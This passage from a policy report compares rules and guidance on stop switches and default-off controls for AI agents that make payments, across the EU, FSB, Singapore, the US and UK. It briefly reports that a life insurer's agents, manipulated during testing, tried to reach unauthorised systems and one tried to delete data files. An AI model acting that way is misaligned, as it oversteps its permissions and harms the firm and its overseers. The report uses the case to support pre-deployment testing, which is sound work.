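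A payment gate could copy this last control. The sample policy's cap of 20 payments a day resets each morning until the permission expires, but under the trading rule a person would have to turn payments back on after the twentieth. That would limit the damage from a fault nobody has noticed, though it would add another routine approval every day.

### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

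The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 to most financial firms in the EU, including banks, insurers, and payment and electronic-money firms. It covers all computer failures and attacks, whether or not they involve AI. Firms must allow only the access that approved work requires, and must test and approve changes to their systems. They must also design their networks so that connections can be cut or isolated instantly to keep a problem from spreading.

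The duty to be able to cut connections requires a stop control, but a blunt one. A bank that disconnects from a payment system to stop a faulty agent also stops its customers' wage and rent payments. With a separate switch for the agent, the bank could stop the agent and keep those payments running. DORA does not require such a switch or a default-off setting for agents, although its access rule makes it hard to justify giving an agent a payment credential before anyone has approved its use.

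DORA also addresses the harm that stopping a system can cause, by requiring firms to have continuity plans and test them at least once a year. A payment firm that turned off its agent and had no staff who still knew how to make payments manually could therefore face legal problems as well as unpaid invoices.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. A firm that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

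These duties have not yet taken effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

The list of high-risk uses includes assessing an individual's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance. It does not include making payments, and its entry on creditworthiness exempts fraud detection. The company's agent would therefore normally fall outside Article 14, both for paying suppliers and for delaying suspicious withdrawals. But the classification depends on what a system is for, so later using the same agent to decide which customers could have an overdraft could be high-risk.

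Even where Article 14 applies, it requires a stop control but not a default-off one. The "safe state" would also need careful definition. For payments, it would have to include a list of payments the bank has not yet responded to, and for holds, it would have to include a decision on whether existing ones stay in place.

### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), whose decisions are not binding, gives the most specific official advice on agents that make payments. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation draft of 10 June 2026, offers twelve practices to all types of financial institution. It lists a "kill switch" as one of six common forms of human oversight and defines it as a mechanism that lets people halt or constrain AI operations. This can be anything from a complete shutdown to a gradual handover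 from the AI system to people, so the definition covers all four levels of control that Meghji recommends.

For agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' funds, the FSB draft describes three controls:

- human approval, or approval by two people, for transactions above a certain value;
- no direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute the payment;
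- a record of the agent's transactions.

The first control assumes that payments are on and the agent can make small ones on its own, while the second has the same effect as leaving `PAYMENTS_ENABLED` off. A value threshold also needs a cap on the total. With a $5,000 threshold and no cap, an agent could pay a fraudulent $50,000 invoice in eleven parts of about $4,545 each without a person seeing any of them.

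An example in an annex comes closest to a default-off switch. A financial institution starts using an agent for operational tasks but bars it from any financial transaction until it has been tested further, including by reviewers who try to talk it into exceeding its limits. The draft also suggests limiting an agent's access to outside systems until the institution is confident that the agent can use them safely. In both cases, as in the sample policy, the institution grants permission only after it has evidence, but the draft does not cover what should happen if the setting is missing or unreadable.

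The draft also recommends investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes. A high approval rate may mean that the agent is nearly always right or that the reviewer has stopped reading. Planting errors in the recommendations can show which, because a careful reviewer should catch them.

The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026. It strengthened its advice on agents, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters story. The FSB now describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses and tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. The practices remain voluntary. The kill-switch definition and payment controls above use the June wording, so a firm citing them in its policy should check them against the final text.

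The final report adds a case from a large life insurer. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), people could manipulate the insurer's agents during testing into trying to reach systems they weren't authorized to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. The insurer found these problems before giving the agents live access, which is the main benefit of testing while a power is off.

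The final report, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), also adds that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gets new tools or prompts. A company that tested its agent with an invoice reader and a drafting tool has learned little about how the agent behaves with a web browser. The gate should therefore turn payments off whenever the agent's model, instructions or tools change, and leave them off until someone has repeated the tests.

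Voluntary guidance can still affect how supervisors treat a bank. The law firm Skadden predicts in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) that the practices will probably influence supervision because they bring together expectations already emerging among major regulators. An examiner might then ask a bank why its agent can make payments without a person's approval, even though no rule forbids it.

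### Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a voluntary framework for organisations in any industry. It advises them to limit an agent's tools and autonomy before deployment, to have a person approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to be able to take a malfunctioning agent offline. The approval step works like a default-off rule for individual actions and would cover most payments.

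The country's central bank, MAS, is also preparing guidelines on AI risk for financial institutions, which it proposed in November 2025. On 5 August 2026, it told parliament that it was still finalising the guidelines and that they would cover AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. They will set out principles rather than fixed technical rules. Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can take a breach into account when it assesses a firm's risk. SAFR, the MAS design with a checkpoint before each action, is not binding either.

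American banks have less official guidance on agents. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, revised its guidance on model risk, the harm a wrong or misused model can do. The revised version excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", American Banker reports. It therefore sets no stop control or default-off control for payment agents.

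Banks still have a general duty to operate safely and soundly despite the exclusion. Duffus told American Banker that regulators have said every bank needs a named person who is responsible for an AI model and can stop or redirect it. She recommends that banks use the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework in the meantime.

According to PYMNTS, Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the UK's FCA, said in June 2026 that legislation "will never keep up" with AI. He said the regulator would have to rely more on judgement, although some areas would still need detailed rules.

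| Rule or guidance | Status | Stop control | Default-off control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Binds brokers and dealers with market access | Not by name, but automatic limits block orders | For people and accounts only |
| EU Regulation 2017/589 | Binds investment firms that trade by algorithm | Yes | In part, through sign-off before launch and the limit on repetitions |
| DORA | Binds most EU financial firms | Yes, for network connections | No |
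| AI Act, Article 14 | Will bind high-risk systems from December 2027 | Yes | No |
| FSB sound practices (June draft) | Voluntary | One of several options | In one example |
| Singapore's agentic framework | Voluntary | Yes | In part, through approval of risky actions |
| MAS guidelines on AI risk | Not final in August 2026 | Principles only | Principles only |
| US model-risk guidance | Excludes agents | No | No |

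The binding trading rules are stricter than any yet written for AI agents that make payments, although a wrong payment can be harder to undo than an order still waiting at an exchange. This is probably partly because trading firms have used algorithms for decades and have had public failures.

### What the Wolters Kluwer survey measured

The Wolters Kluwer survey does not show that most banks would be unable to stop an agent if they had to, although American Banker's 72% headline about the survey suggests this.

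The headline combines two answers to a question that asked bankers where their employers were least prepared. In a response to the FSB's consultation, Stephen T reported the exact shares as 34.35% for kill-switch protocols and 37.83% for failure reporting, or 79 and 87 of the 230 respondents. The 87 who chose failure reporting did not name kill switches as the problem.

The question asked people to choose the weakest of several areas, so the 34% who chose kill switches does not measure how many banks lack one. A banker whose employer has a tested kill switch might still choose it if the other areas are stronger, and a banker whose employer has none might choose failure reporting because it is in an even worse state. The true share of banks without a kill switch could be higher or lower than 34%.

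The survey also counted people, not banks, and several respondents may work for the same bank. If the 230 respondents were a random sample of bankers, the margin of error on the 34% would be about six percentage points. The result still suggests that many bankers worry about their ability to stop a model. To learn how many banks can stop one, researchers would have to ask each bank when it last turned off a live system and how long that took.

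Respondents also chose the area where agents without enough human control pose the greatest risk. Lending and underwriting came first with 33%, followed by debt collection with 30%. Payments were not in the top two, which may reflect where banks are using agents as much as how dangerous each use is.

### Limits on customers' agents

In October 2026, large US financial firms limited customers' AI agents in different ways. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* compiles the measures from Axios, Reuters and other outlets.

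| Firm | Reported limit |
|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks third-party agents from its platforms |
| Citi | Doesn't let agents log in to customers' accounts or transact directly, but allows some read-only access through approved providers |
| Bank of America | Limits agents' access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable for their payments |
| JPMorgan Chase | Restricts outside agents, and its chief executive has ruled out admitting just any of them |
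| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents |

Citi's policy is close to a default-off control. An outside agent has no access unless it comes through an approved provider, and even then it can only read. Axios reported that many banks had approved this kind of read-only access or were moving towards it. The company in the example also separates reading from paying, letting its agent read and draft while payments are off.

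But a bank can enforce such a rule only if it can recognise an agent, which is difficult when a customer has given the agent her own login details. The block then depends on the bank detecting unusual behaviour, so it is not a hard switch. Separate credentials for agents, without permission to make payments, would be more reliable if customers used them.

Banks can also control the payment instead of the login. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC on 14 October that the bank was working with AI providers to ensure that a human authorises any money leaving an account. If the bank confirmed each payment with the customer through a device the agent can't use, recognising the agent at login would matter less, though the customer would still have to read what she was approving.

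These measures mainly concern customers' agents, but they could also affect a company that lets its own agent pay through a bank's website with a clerk's login. The bank might block the session partway through a run, and the company would then have to find out which payments had gone through. Before turning payments on, a company should ask its bank which kinds of automated access it permits.

### Banks' own agents

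Banks have more control over agents they run themselves, because they can put a gate in front of the payment system. The FSB's June draft describes banks as adopting AI quickly for operations and risk management, but more cautiously for customer-facing work that involves core financial decisions. American Banker reports that banks are deploying agents in areas including software development, loan processing, underwriting and customer service.

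Some banks are buying agent systems with the controls built in. PYMNTS reports that in May 2026 Fiserv, which supplies software to banks, launched agentOS, a system for running agents in core banking, payments and customer service. It includes kill switches, human approval steps and audit trails. Six banks helped build it, and by August two institutions were running it in beta.

A product with a "kill switch" may still have payments turned on by default. Before buying one, a bank should ask whether a newly installed agent can make payments, what happens when the switch service is down, and whether the switch covers agents from other suppliers, since watching someone press the button in a demonstration won't show any of this.

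### Should regulators require specific controls?

The FSB's consultation drew calls for firmer rules as well as objections to detailed ones. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large financial firms, broadly supported the FSB's practices but wanted them to remain optional examples that supervisors would not turn into requirements.

GFMA argues that rigid, technology-specific expectations would soon become obsolete, because ways of governing agents are new and firms do not yet apply them uniformly. It also objects to any suggestion that every use of AI needs human oversight. For low-risk internal work, it thinks automated checks and alerts may be effective and easier to sustain than manual reviews that add nothing. Global firms also face different rules in different countries, which raise costs and may conflict.

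Reviewers catch less as requests pile up, which is a good objection to universal human review. The objection is weaker against a default-off switch for payments, because a person has to decide only when the power is first turned on and when the permission expires, not for every invoice. The default-off principle has lasted since the 1960s, so it is unlikely to become obsolete with the next model. A rule that named a particular flag service or a fixed polling interval would be much more likely to become outdated.

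GFMA points out that each AI provider has its own guardrails, logs and control interfaces, so a firm that uses several may have to build separate controls for each and may find it harder to change providers. This is a reason for the firm to put the kill switch in its own gate, where the same code can check a payment whichever model proposed it.

Some respondents wanted the FSB to go further. MSP Advisory points out that the FSB prefers performance thresholds set in advance, but concedes in its draft that these might be harder to set for agents. MSP Advisory compares this with trading, where a desk that can't state its limits isn't allowed to trade. It recommends that firms define in advance an important agent's permitted and prohibited actions, hard limits and triggers for human review.

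The comparison works better for payment agents than for research assistants. A company can list the payees, amounts and totals it permits for a payment agent and refuse everything else, but nobody can list in advance everything a research assistant might reasonably do. The difficulty that the FSB concedes is therefore much smaller for payment agents.

Stephen T, an individual respondent, argues for a kill switch that firms must test. A firm would set a target for how long it takes to fully deactivate an agent after deciding to stop it, and practise meeting that target. Deactivation would have to cover the agent's credentials, open sessions and tools, and any credentials it had passed to other agents.

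A single deadline would not suit all firms. In the earlier example of 60 payments a minute, a firm that stopped payments within five minutes could still send out $600,000. A firm that kept to the sample policy's cap could lose at most $20,000 that day, however long it took to stop. A regulator could instead require each firm to set its own deadline based on the money at risk, test it and show the results. That would give Stephen T the tested control he wants and firms the flexibility GFMA asks for.

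The case for firmer rules is strongest where nobody can reverse the agent's action. Tokenization Systems' *Response to Consultation* quotes the FSB's warning that correcting an agent's actions can be "difficult or impossible for humans", and adds that the dominant settlement scheme for agents' payments has no chargeback, the process that refunds a card customer for a disputed payment. Tokenization Systems is a vendor, and its point does not apply to agents that pay by ordinary credit card. But it suggests that a rule should depend on how a payment settles as well as on its size, since a $500 payment that nobody can recall may deserve more caution than a $2,000 card purchase.

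Like advocates of firmer rules, GFMA says that approval before deployment is not enough for systems whose capabilities may change afterwards, and it wants the FSB to address monitoring while an agent runs. It also asked the FSB to stop describing agents as "synthetic employees", and the final report dropped the phrase. The FSB kept its practices voluntary, as GFMA wanted, and let each firm choose the triggers that send an agent's payment to a person.
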